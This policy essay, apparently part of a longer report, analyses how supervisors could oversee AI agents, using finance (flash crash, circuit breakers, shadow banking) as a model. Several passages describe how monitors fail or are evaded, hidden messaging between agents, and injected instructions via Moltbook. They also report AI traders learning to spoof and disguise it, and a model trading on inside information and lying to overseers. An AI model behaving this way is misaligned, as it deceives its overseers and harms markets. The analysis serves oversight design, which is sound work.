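Stock markets had this problem before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager had decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the manager used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* puts the contracts' value at $4.1 billion and says a sale of that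 size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

The algorithm treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-speed traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster as real buyers disappeared.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.32 pm | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2.45 pm and 28 seconds | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
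| Next few minutes | E-mini prices steady and begin to recover |
| 2.51 pm | The algorithm stops selling |
| 18 May | Regulators publish preliminary findings |
| 30 September | Regulators publish their full explanation |

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level. The exchange's software imposed the pause under a fixed rule, so no official had to notice the problem or agree on its cause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buyers came back after the pause even though the algorithm was still selling. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it shows that trading can be paused before anyone knows what went wrong. The publication dates from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* show how long it can take to find the cause. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the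 preliminary findings alone drew on data for more than 19 billion shares.

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, so it never tripped. Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved too far too fast, and later price bands outside which nobody can trade. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading in all American shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020.

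### Reading compliance from the records

Supervision could become faster in three ways. A supervisor could read compliance directly from transaction records instead of waiting for firms to report it. It could use AI agents to look for problems. Or it could set rules that slow or stop activity automatically, as the exchange did in 2010.

*Embedded supervision* (Auer 2019) proposes that supervisors read records directly in markets that use a distributed ledger, a shared record that many participants keep and check. If a bank held its loans and bonds as tokens on such a ledger, a program could add up what the bank owned and owed, apply the risk weights, and work out at any moment whether it had enough capital. Cryptography could let the supervisor see the totals without seeing the individual trades.

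Automatic supervision also gives a firm a new reason to falsify the ledger. In Auer's model, outside verifiers approve each block of transactions and lose a deposit if anyone later reverses the block. If erasing one trade would save a bank £2 million, the verifiers must stand to lose more than £2 million, or the bank could afford to bribe them. Auer therefore suggests that a supervisor who wants to rely on the ledger in real time could require larger deposits. Courts and property registries would still have to guarantee that a token represents the house or bond behind it.

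A supervisor of agents could use the same approach to check every minute that each agent's bond still covered its open jobs. But faster checks only detect breaches of existing rules, and all ten banks in the fire sale were selling bonds to comply with the rules.

### Agents that supervise agents

To find problems that no rule describes, a supervisor could use agents of its own. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight for AI in finance:

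- **Self-regulation modules** sit beside each model and can slow or isolate it within milliseconds. They record every intervention in a log that nobody can alter.
- **Firm-level modules** combine the signals from thousands of models, compare them with the firm's limits and cash, and trip a circuit breaker if the total goes too far.
- **Regulators' agents** receive anonymised totals from many firms, look for collusion or concentration, and can issue compulsory changes to firms' controls.
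- **Independent auditors** run their own checks.

Kurshan and colleagues use spoofing as their case study. A trader spoofs by placing orders it intends to cancel in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, an AI trader given only the task of making a profit learned to spoof. Another model learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary trading, until researchers trained a detector against it and it could avoid detection only by trading honestly. Kurshan and colleagues propose placing such a detector beside each model, with broader versions at the firm and the regulator to catch agents that spoof together.

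But the experiments tested individual remedies, and nobody has yet run the four layers together. The design is also slowest where systemic risk is greatest. The modules beside each model act in milliseconds, but in the spoofing example the regulator's module flags a pattern for a person to investigate. If a regulator can change every firm's controls at once, one faulty change can break them all, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

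*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes connecting the authorities' AI systems directly to those of banks. A central bank could then run a system-wide exercise like the Bank of England's, which took more than a year, by questioning the banks' AI systems instead of their managers. This would work only if the AI systems answered honestly. The paper itself cites an experiment in which researchers told a language model to maximise profit and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

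### Automatic brakes and automatic loans

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond in steps. Triggers would include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually quickly. The system would start by charging the agents involved more for each transaction or limiting how often they could act. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The supervisor would need to decide in advance which activities are essential, because there would be no time to argue about it during a pause.

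Stopping an agent is harder than stopping trade in a share, because the agent may have passed parts of its task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose tracking every delegated task, so that a stop reaches all of them, and having a procedure for restarting safely. They would also let some automated systems order a stop, since people may be too slow.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) also asked whether financial markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden didn't propose a design, but called it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action. A report carried by Euronext presented the speech as a change after years of insistence that existing rules were enough.

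Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to lend automatically. They expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take only minutes or hours, because each bank's AI system will try to sell before the others. Under their proposal, banks would get cash or securities as soon as a market indicator crossed a set threshold, without waiting for a committee.

A bank's decision to sell early depends partly on whether it expects the central bank to lend in time. Suppose selling early costs the bank £2 million for certain, while holding on costs nothing if the loan arrives in time and £20 million if it doesn't. If the bank thinks there is a 15% chance the loan will come too late, it expects to lose £3 million by holding on, so it sells. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it expects to lose £1 million, so it holds on. A believable promise of automatic loans could therefore prevent some of the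 panics in which banks would have needed those loans.

A published threshold also creates moral hazard, which Danielsson and Uthemann would limit by requiring collateral and lending less than the collateral is worth. They also suggest that a central bank's AI system could choose the intervention, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that AI is least reliable in unprecedented crises. A fixed threshold is cruder but doesn't depend on the system interpreting the crisis correctly.

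### Whether a brake can work in time

In their fourth chapter, Nagaraj and Lee work out that monitoring can keep an agent within safe limits only if the average time to detect a problem plus the time to react is shorter than the time the agent takes to drift outside them.

Their worked example is a trading agent with a limit on its leverage. It starts 2 units below the limit, and a fault pushes its leverage up by 0.1 units a second, so there are 20 seconds to stop it. Each check gives only weak evidence. The average detection time is the interval between checks × (½ + ln(1/α)/D), where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and D is how much information each check provides. With α = 0.001 and D = 0.2, detection takes about 35 checks. The first row below is Nagaraj and Lee's own case, and the others change one or two settings:

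| Interval between checks | Response | Detection | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 seconds | Automatic brake | 3.5 s | 0.05 s | 3.55 s |
| 0.5 seconds | Automatic brake | 17.5 s | 0.05 s | 17.6 s |
| 1 second | Automatic brake | 35 s | 0.05 s | 35.1 s |
| 0.1 seconds | A person | 3.5 s | 120 s | 123.5 s |

With checks every half-second, the brake would often be too late, because that interval looks just fast enough only for the average of 17.6 seconds. A person who needs two minutes to respond can't stop this agent, however good the monitor is.

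Making false alarms much rarer would delay detection by only a few seconds. In the standard theory that Nagaraj and Lee use, α = 0.001 allows one false alarm per 1,000 checks, so this brake might trip wrongly every 100 seconds. Allowing only one false alarm in a trading day of six and a half hours would raise the average detection time from 3.5 to 6.2 seconds, which still leaves plenty of time. If a supervisor watched 1,000 such agents and wanted one false alarm a day among all of them, the average detection time would be 9.7 seconds.

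That is a surprisingly small burden, but only because the formula treats every check as independent evidence. Two readings taken a tenth of a second apart from the same faulty data feed provide almost the same evidence. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that monitors can miss a fault that repeatedly appears and disappears too quickly to detect, even if it does damage each time.

### Failures that no monitor sees

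Faster checks don't help if none of the monitors measures what is going wrong. Suppose every monitor of a coding agent counts how many files it deletes, but none records which files. If the agent switches from deleting temporary files to deleting the company's main program at the same rate, the monitors' readings stay the same. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no number of such monitors, however fast or precise, will detect the change. This doesn't mean that every system has an invisible failure. Adding a monitor that reads the file names would reveal this one, but someone has to notice the gap before an attacker does.

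They also recommend monitoring what an agent attempts as well as what happens. If a control blocks most of an agent's bad orders, the agent's trading record will look healthy, but the attempted orders would reveal the problem.

Supervisors' agents may share the flaws of the agents they watch, or of one another. Adding monitors helps only up to a point if they tend to make the same errors. Five monitors that read the same log will all be misled if someone falsifies it. Danielsson and Uthemann expect central banks to have little choice but to buy AI from outside companies, and banks will mostly buy from a handful of vendors too. Kurshan and colleagues propose using monitors from different vendors and with different designs, including simple fixed rules, which at least don't share a language model's weaknesses.

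A compromised monitor is a separate danger, because if the supervisor averages all the readings, one dishonest monitor can shift the result by any amount. Using the median prevents this as long as fewer than half the monitors are dishonest, but detection takes about 57% longer. Ten monitors that each check once a minute leave gaps of 60 seconds if they check together and 6 seconds if they take turns. An attacker can learn a regular schedule, so Nagaraj and Lee would vary the timing slightly within each turn, which keeps every gap below 12 seconds.

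Reid and colleagues add that agents may coordinate through hidden messages, or drift into communicating in ways people can't read. A supervisor monitoring the whole population might still notice the effects, such as thousands of agents buying the same thing, without understanding the messages. Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, so somebody would have to decide in advance which patterns justify an automatic response.

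### Harm that is final at once

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result is a proof that adding monitors or making them faster does not reduce the risk of disastrous actions that nobody can reverse, such as a completed bank transfer. Suppose an agent's permissions give it a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of taking such an action. Over a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%, regardless of the number or speed of monitors. Removing permissions that account for half the daily risk would reduce it to about 17%.

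The proof assumes that the harmful act takes no time and that nothing the supervisor does while the agent is running changes how likely the act is. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption.

Real incidents often give warning. If a monitor notices at 2 pm that someone has hijacked an agent and shuts it down, the agent can't send a disastrous payment at 2.05 pm. The assumption excludes this case, because a shutdown would change the chance of harm. The result therefore applies best to disasters that arrive without warning, and is too pessimistic about those that build up.

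The assumption also does not apply when there is a compulsory delay before the act becomes final. Nagaraj and Lee agree that the risk then becomes partly controllable, and more so the further the delay exceeds the time needed to detect and react. They classify the delay as prevention because someone has to build it into the system beforehand. That is reasonable, but a delay prevents nothing unless a monitor or a person uses the time, so delays and monitoring are better treated as a single control.

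Suppose payments above £10,000 are held for ten minutes, and five reviewers each need one minute to check a suspicious payment. They can check 50 in that time. If an attack produces 600, the other 550 go through unless the rule cancels any suspicious payment that nobody has approved. A delay is also a poor safeguard for trading, because a sensible order may become a bad one within ten minutes.

### How a pause can backfire

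China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January, prices hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second limit prevented them from doing so, and the market closed within a couple of minutes. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of use. AI agents could calculate how close a limit was and join such a rush sooner than people could.

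Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring system from agents to make it harder to game. Hiding them might reduce the rush to act before a pause, but honest firms need to know when their agents might stop, and agents could infer a hidden limit from when pauses occur.

Even a justified pause creates a backlog. If agents send a platform 6,000 requests a minute and it can handle 8,000, a ten-minute pause leaves 60,000 requests waiting. After the restart, the platform has spare capacity for only 2,000 a minute, so it needs half an hour to catch up. If the agents resend every unanswered request, catching up takes longer, and the surge could trip the breaker again.

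Separate pauses can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US rules for pausing trading in individual shares and funds triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Traders couldn't tell what some funds were worth because the shares they held weren't trading. Similarly, if one service in a chain of agents stopped, the others might keep running with missing or outdated information. A supervisor should include pauses in the simulations it uses to test the effects of shocks.

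### Faster supervision or tighter limits

Danielsson and Uthemann think the authorities have to become faster because private firms will. Competition rewards firms that take people out of decisions, so rules that slow AI down will face constant pressure. Nagaraj and Lee would put more effort into restricting agents beforehand. In their final chapter, they argue that removing a dangerous permission protects against every future attacker, however capable, while detection has to keep improving as attackers do.

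Much of the disagreement arises because each pair has a different kind of harm in mind. An agent that answers customers' questions doesn't need to delete a database, so its owner can remove that permission with little effect on its work. In a bank run or a fire sale, every withdrawal or sale may be legitimate, and the harm comes from thousands of them happening together. Taking away permission to sell would prevent a fire sale only by closing the market. For collective harm, a supervisor needs brakes or emergency loans that work in time.

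After the flash crash, American regulators did some of both. Besides the price limits, they adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. The rule probably wouldn't have stopped the E-mini sale, which consisted of many ordinary orders. It was better suited to a fault like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 when its software sent millions of unintended orders. The rule was in force by then, but the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's checks had been inadequate.

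## Agents outside the reach of supervision

The broker rule covered Knight because Knight was a registered broker. Many AI agents have no registered firm behind them, so they fall outside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around the firms and activities a supervisor covers. Bank supervisors have struggled with this boundary for decades, especially in the years before 2008.

### Money market funds and the boundary problem

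Shadow banking means doing a bank's work outside the rules for banks. A money market fund, for example, sells shares at $1 each, lends the money to companies and banks for short periods, and lets investors cash in their shares any day. Before 2008, the shares looked to investors like a bank account that paid more interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulated the funds as investments, but they didn't have to hold capital, had no deposit insurance and couldn't borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency.

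When some money market funds' assets lost value in 2007, the companies that ran the funds covered the losses, so investors had little reason to worry. Nobody covered the Reserve Primary Fund's losses when its Lehman debt lost value, even though it managed $65 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Money Market Funds and Systemic Risk* (2012). *Twenty‑Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck* (Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the run on money market funds slowed only when the federal government stepped in to support them, three days after Reserve announced a share price of 97 cents. The government thus guaranteed an industry that had never paid for deposit insurance.

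*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) gives a general reason why such industries grow. Effective rules make business less profitable inside the regulated sector than just outside it, so business moves out. Suppose capital costs a lender 10% a year and borrowed money costs 3%. A bank that must fund 8% of a £100 loan with capital pays £3.56 a year to finance it. An unsupervised lender with 1% capital pays £3.07, so it can undercut the bank, and the gap widens if the supervisor raises the requirement.

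In a panic, money flows back towards supervised firms. Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022), in *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, measured how much of the American financial system was supervised over four decades. Supervised institutions' share of financial assets rose from about 65% in the early 1980s to about 75% in 2020, but unsupervised institutions played a larger part in the lending boom before 2008. Arseneau and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused this shift, but they think that tracking it might have given a warning. The main tools that American regulators can adjust over the credit cycle, bank stress tests and the countercyclical buffer, reach only about a third of supervised assets.

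Work could move from supervised to unsupervised agents, and back again. If registration and testing add 10p to a task that costs 50p, some owners will use an unregistered agent. Suppose supervised providers can handle 1 million tasks an hour and usually handle 800,000, while unsupervised agents handle another 500,000. If someone finds a serious flaw in a popular open-weight model and half of the unsupervised work moves to the supervised providers, they face 1,050,000 tasks an hour and start to fail their own customers.

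### Five kinds of unsupervised agent

A shadow agent ecosystem consists of agents that do similar work to supervised agents but fall outside the rules, along with the services these unsupervised agents use. Most of it may be legal. The EU AI Act is a good test of how much existing law covers because its scope is wide. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and to systems whose output people use there. The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority.

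However, most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. The EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the other documents suggested such uses.

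The first kind of unsupervised agent runs privately on an open-weight model. The Act exempts purely personal use, but it covers the same agent once its owner uses it for work, as *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) points out. If 100,000 people's home agents all sold the same shares, they could move the market, yet probably none of those people would count as a deployer. The model's developer may have duties, although the Act excuses open-source models from some documentation unless they pose systemic risk. But the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, even if ordered to.

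Staff may also use agents without their employer's knowledge. *The Moltbot Phenomenon*, a web article, repeats a finding by the security company Token Security that employees at 22% of its business customers were running the agent later called OpenClaw, mostly without approval. These customers may not be typical. Since the use is professional, the exemption for personal use doesn't apply, but an employer could argue that the agent was never under its authority. A bank's supervisor can still hold the bank responsible for its staff, so existing financial rules cover these agents fairly well once someone discovers them.

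The Act covers many agents hosted abroad, but enforcement is weak because a company with no office or assets in the EU can ignore a fine. Its scope also has a gap. Suppose an agent in Singapore floods a French clinic's booking system on behalf of an owner in Brazil. No provider or deployer is in the EU, and it is debatable whether the clinic "uses" the agent's output. Computer misuse laws might apply, but they punish an attack only after it has happened.

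It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers agents used only inside AI laboratories (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service "for own use in the Union", which seems to include a laboratory's internal agents. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product's release. Pistillo reads the Act as possibly covering an agent that helps a laboratory's lawyers, but not one developed only for research. If OpenAI had run its July 2026 evaluation in the EU, it could have claimed the testing exemption. That exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue over whether an agent that breaks out of a test is then operating in those conditions. California's law is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from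 internal use.

The last kind of agent holds the secret key to its own crypto-asset account, so it can pay for its own servers and models and might keep running after its owner has lost interest. The Act gives duties to people and organisations, so it has little effect if nobody can find the one responsible for the agent. EU crypto rules cover exchanges and other service providers, which must check who controls a private account when a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from it. The rules don't cover payments between two private accounts. Such agents are probably rare, but they would be the hardest to supervise.

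### Ordering someone to act

An agent may have a developer, a host, a deployer and a user, none of whom controls the whole. Such an agent is harder to supervise than a bank, which has a licence that a supervisor can withdraw, a balance sheet that shows what it owes, and directors who must answer for it.

Deciding who is responsible for an automated decision need not be a serious problem within one organisation. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that it hadn't discriminated because no person had decided to, but the data protection regulator rejected this because the authority had chosen to use the system. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents pass work between companies.

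Suppose a German furniture retailer's agent asks a Dutch freight broker's agent for a cheap shipping rate. The broker's agent buys price data from an agent belonging to a firm outside the EU. This third agent finds prices by making provisional container bookings and letting them lapse. It makes 50,000 of these bookings a day, so exporters can't reserve space on ships that then leave half empty.

| Company | What it knows | What it can stop | Can an EU supervisor reach it? |
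|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The quote | Its own requests to the broker | Yes |
| Broker | Who supplied the prices | Its purchases from the data firm | Yes |
| Data firm | How its agent finds prices | All the bookings | Hardly |

The data firm knows about the false bookings and could stop them, but it is outside the supervisor's reach. If it sells prices to 30 brokers, ordering one of them to stop buying would barely reduce the bookings. The model's developer can't help if the firm runs its own copy of an open-weight model. But if the firm rents its server in Ireland, the hosting company could shut the server down in minutes, along with anything else the firm runs there. The firm could then rent a server elsewhere, so the supervisor should also forbid all brokers to buy prices obtained through false bookings. The shipping lines might solve the problem sooner by charging a deposit for each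 booking.

The AI Act probably wouldn't provide the power for any of these orders, because finding freight prices is not on its list of high-risk uses. A 2026 amendment does help with divided knowledge, but only when a company adapts someone else's system for a high-risk use. That company then becomes the provider, and the original provider must share documents and known weaknesses and give access for testing. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system in this way. The amendment also wouldn't cover the broker's agent, which only bought a service and didn't adapt a system.

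### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs continuously on its user's own computer. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to the law firm Baker Botts, users can choose among many models and add downloadable "skills", and the agent has wide access to the computer. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 copies publicly reachable over the internet on 31 January 2026, although the project's documentation advised against exposing it this way. The largest group was in the United States, followed by China and Singapore, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Other copies were probably hidden from the scan.

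Moltbook, a social network where only agents can post, opened on 28 January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. The security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 accounts that had posted or commented. A supervisor relying on registrations would have overestimated the active population eightfold.

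OpenClaw has no central server, so there was no one a supervisor could order to switch the agents off. Moltbook did have a central server. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents that joined Moltbook fetched a file of instructions from it every 30 minutes and carried them out. Anyone who took control of that file could have given new instructions to most of the connected agents within half an hour. Wiz also found that outsiders could alter live posts, and Fortune (2026) warned that "potentially millions" of agents might obey instructions hidden in them. Judging by the count of active agents, the real number was probably much smaller, but many agents had access to their owners' files and passwords.

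Both projects soon gained ties to companies that regulators already knew. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) records that OpenAI recruited Steinberger in February and Meta bought Moltbook in March. A regulator could now send Meta an order about Moltbook, but people who had installed OpenClaw still had their own copies.

### Rules for activities

One way to deal with the boundary is to regulate what agents do, whoever runs them. A rule against false bookings would apply equally to a large company's agent and a student's. This approach also interferes least with open development, because it doesn't regulate publishing models or code.

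But the rule has to describe the activity correctly. American law regulates deposit brokers, who place other people's money in banks, by limiting which banks may accept that money. The law exempts agents whose primary purpose is something else, and this exemption would probably cover a general-purpose assistant that moves its owner's savings to whichever bank pays most. Similarly, Reed and colleagues report that the British regulator Ofcom could investigate how the platform X handled illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

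Activity rules also miss harm that arises from many lawful acts combined, as in a fire sale. Enforcing the rules requires finding the person behind each act, which may depend on identity checks that reduce privacy for everyone.

### Duties on chokepoints

A supervisor could instead give duties to the few services that most agents need:

| Chokepoint | Possible duty | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
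| Compute host | Verify customers and suspend a named agent on request | Agents on home computers or with hosts abroad | Small developers must identify themselves to rent a server |
| Model provider | Detect misuse across accounts and cut it off | Open-weight models | The provider reads more of what customers ask |
| Payment network | Refuse agents with no known owner | Harm that involves no payment, such as false bookings | A record of what people's agents buy |

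An incident in June 2026 showed how powerful and blunt such duties can be. Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's most capable models. Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Masnick's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), a jailbreak triggered the incident. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that American developers can now expect the government to suspend their flagship products with little warning.

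For agents that depend on a model, an order like this has the same effect as an outage at the provider. A macroprudential supervisor should therefore be able to order something narrower, such as suspending one account or one dangerous tool. The threat of a sudden shutdown may also lead careful firms to keep an open-weight model in reserve, which is a sensible backup but makes them harder to supervise through the provider.

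### Conditions on supervised firms

Supervisors can also limit how supervised firms deal with unsupervised agents. Under European guidelines in effect since 2017, banks should set limits on their lending to each shadow bank and to shadow banks as a group. A bank could similarly let each unregistered agent pay out no more than £100 a day. A limit on the whole group matters more, because a million agents could each stay within £100 and together move £100 million a day.

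These conditions protect supervised firms without requiring anyone to find every agent. They do nothing about harm among unsupervised agents, and may exclude people who run their own agents to keep their affairs private from large companies. A bank could let these customers prove that they own an agent without disclosing which model it uses or what else it does.

### A regular review of the perimeter

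Whichever rules a supervisor chooses, it will need to keep checking what they leave out. It could adapt the measure that Arseneau and colleagues propose for finance to track the unsupervised share of agent activity. Suppose supervised agents' monthly tasks grow from 80 million to 100 million while unsupervised agents' tasks grow from 20 million to 60 million. The supervised sector looks healthy, but the unsupervised share has risen from 20% to 37.5%. Hosts and payment networks could report totals without naming users, although the count would miss agents running on home computers.

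A fixed schedule makes it harder for a supervisor to put off an unwelcome review, but the reviews may come too late. A review every December would have missed Moltbook's entire existence as an independent company. The supervisor could add a rule that sudden growth in active agents, rather than registrations, triggers an early review.

Frequent reviews would also leave volunteers unsure whether their project might soon face heavy compliance requirements. Mehta would spare small and open-source projects those requirements, which seems right for hobbyists. But if the exemption covers anyone who uses open-source software, Goodhart's argument implies that large companies will move their agents onto it. It would be safer to exempt people who publish code and apply the rules to companies that use it to run large fleets of agents.

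## Who would supervise the ecosystem, and with what powers

Someone would have to write that exemption, combine firms' registers, run the stress tests and decide when to use the brakes. No authority yet has all these jobs for AI agents. In finance, governments have divided similar jobs in four ways.

### Four supervisors of whole financial systems

| Body | Mandate | Data | Powers | Main weakness |
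|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | Find and respond to threats to the country's financial stability | Its members' data, and a research office that can subpoena financial firms | Designate firms, and recommend stricter rules to other regulators | It can't order its members to act |
| Financial Policy Committee (UK) | Find and reduce risks to the whole British financial system | Supervisors' data on individual firms | Order regulators to use certain tools, and recommend anything else | Its orders cover only tools that Parliament has approved |
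| European Systemic Risk Board | Watch for threats to the EU's whole financial system | Mostly totals from national and EU authorities | Issue warnings and recommendations | Nobody has to obey it |
| Financial Stability Board | Coordinate national authorities across borders | What its members agree to share | Agree standards and publish reviews of who has adopted them | It has no legal force |

FSOC is a council of existing regulators with ten votes, and each regulator answers to its own statute. In 2012 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't win a majority of commissioners for tougher rules on money market funds. The council then proposed a formal recommendation, which the commission would have had to adopt or reject in writing. The commission passed its own version in July 2014, nearly six years after the run on the Reserve Primary Fund.

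The Financial Policy Committee consists of Bank of England officials, the head of the FCA, five outside experts and a non-voting Treasury official. It can act on many firms at once. In 2014 it recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages should be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. In 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the whole market stayed within it. The 2025 version is more macroprudential because it limits the share of these mortgages across the whole market rather than at each lender.

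The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) relies on embarrassing countries into acting. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, and in 2019 it issued recommendations to six of them because it thought they still hadn't done enough.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions under a charter that creates no legal obligations. It still has influence because members usually adopt at home the standards they agree on, and can review one another's progress. But those members already had powers over banks. A similar network for AI would achieve less if its members had no powers over AI companies.

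### What a supervisor of agents would need

To fix a problem like the payee checker that 25 banks use without knowing that it depends on model A, a supervisor would need access to records from banks, developers and suppliers, because no single firm has them all. It would also need technical staff, because a second payee checker might run on model B and still have the same weakness, which a lawyer couldn't detect by reading the two contracts.

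The supervisor would then need the power to act on all 25 banks at once. If it wrote to them one at a time, they might all choose the same second checker and still share a common exposure, now to that checker. A joint order could divide the banks among several checkers and stagger the changes.

The supervisor would need to be independent of both the developer of model A, which would not want to lose customers, and the government, since a minister might not want to embarrass an important national company. Someone must also be able to question and overrule the supervisor, because a mistaken order would disrupt 25 banks at once.

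The Financial Policy Committee comes closest to meeting these requirements. It publishes a record of its meetings, and its members answer questions in Parliament. But its orders go to financial regulators, so it couldn't compel a hospital or a shipping broker to do anything.

### Bodies that would test models before release

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced AI models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokers that polices them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and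 later required for selling in the United States.

If the tests found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). This would give it power over several firms at once. Competing companies could hardly arrange a joint slowdown themselves without worrying about competition law.

Days later, news emerged of a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would jointly set safety standards. The plan left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

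FINRA supervises interactions more than either plan would. It combines order records from many brokers to look for manipulation that no single broker could see. The published outlines of the plans copy FINRA's funding model and legal position, but not this part of its work.

In September the administration chose a looser arrangement, in which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force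 Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. It is also microprudential, since an auditor that examines one company can't see what its systems have in common with those of the other five.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

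- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on 3 December. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the checking.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

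The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. That limit resembles a macroprudential tool because it could apply to all leading developers together, but it controls the speed of development, not how agents interact. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

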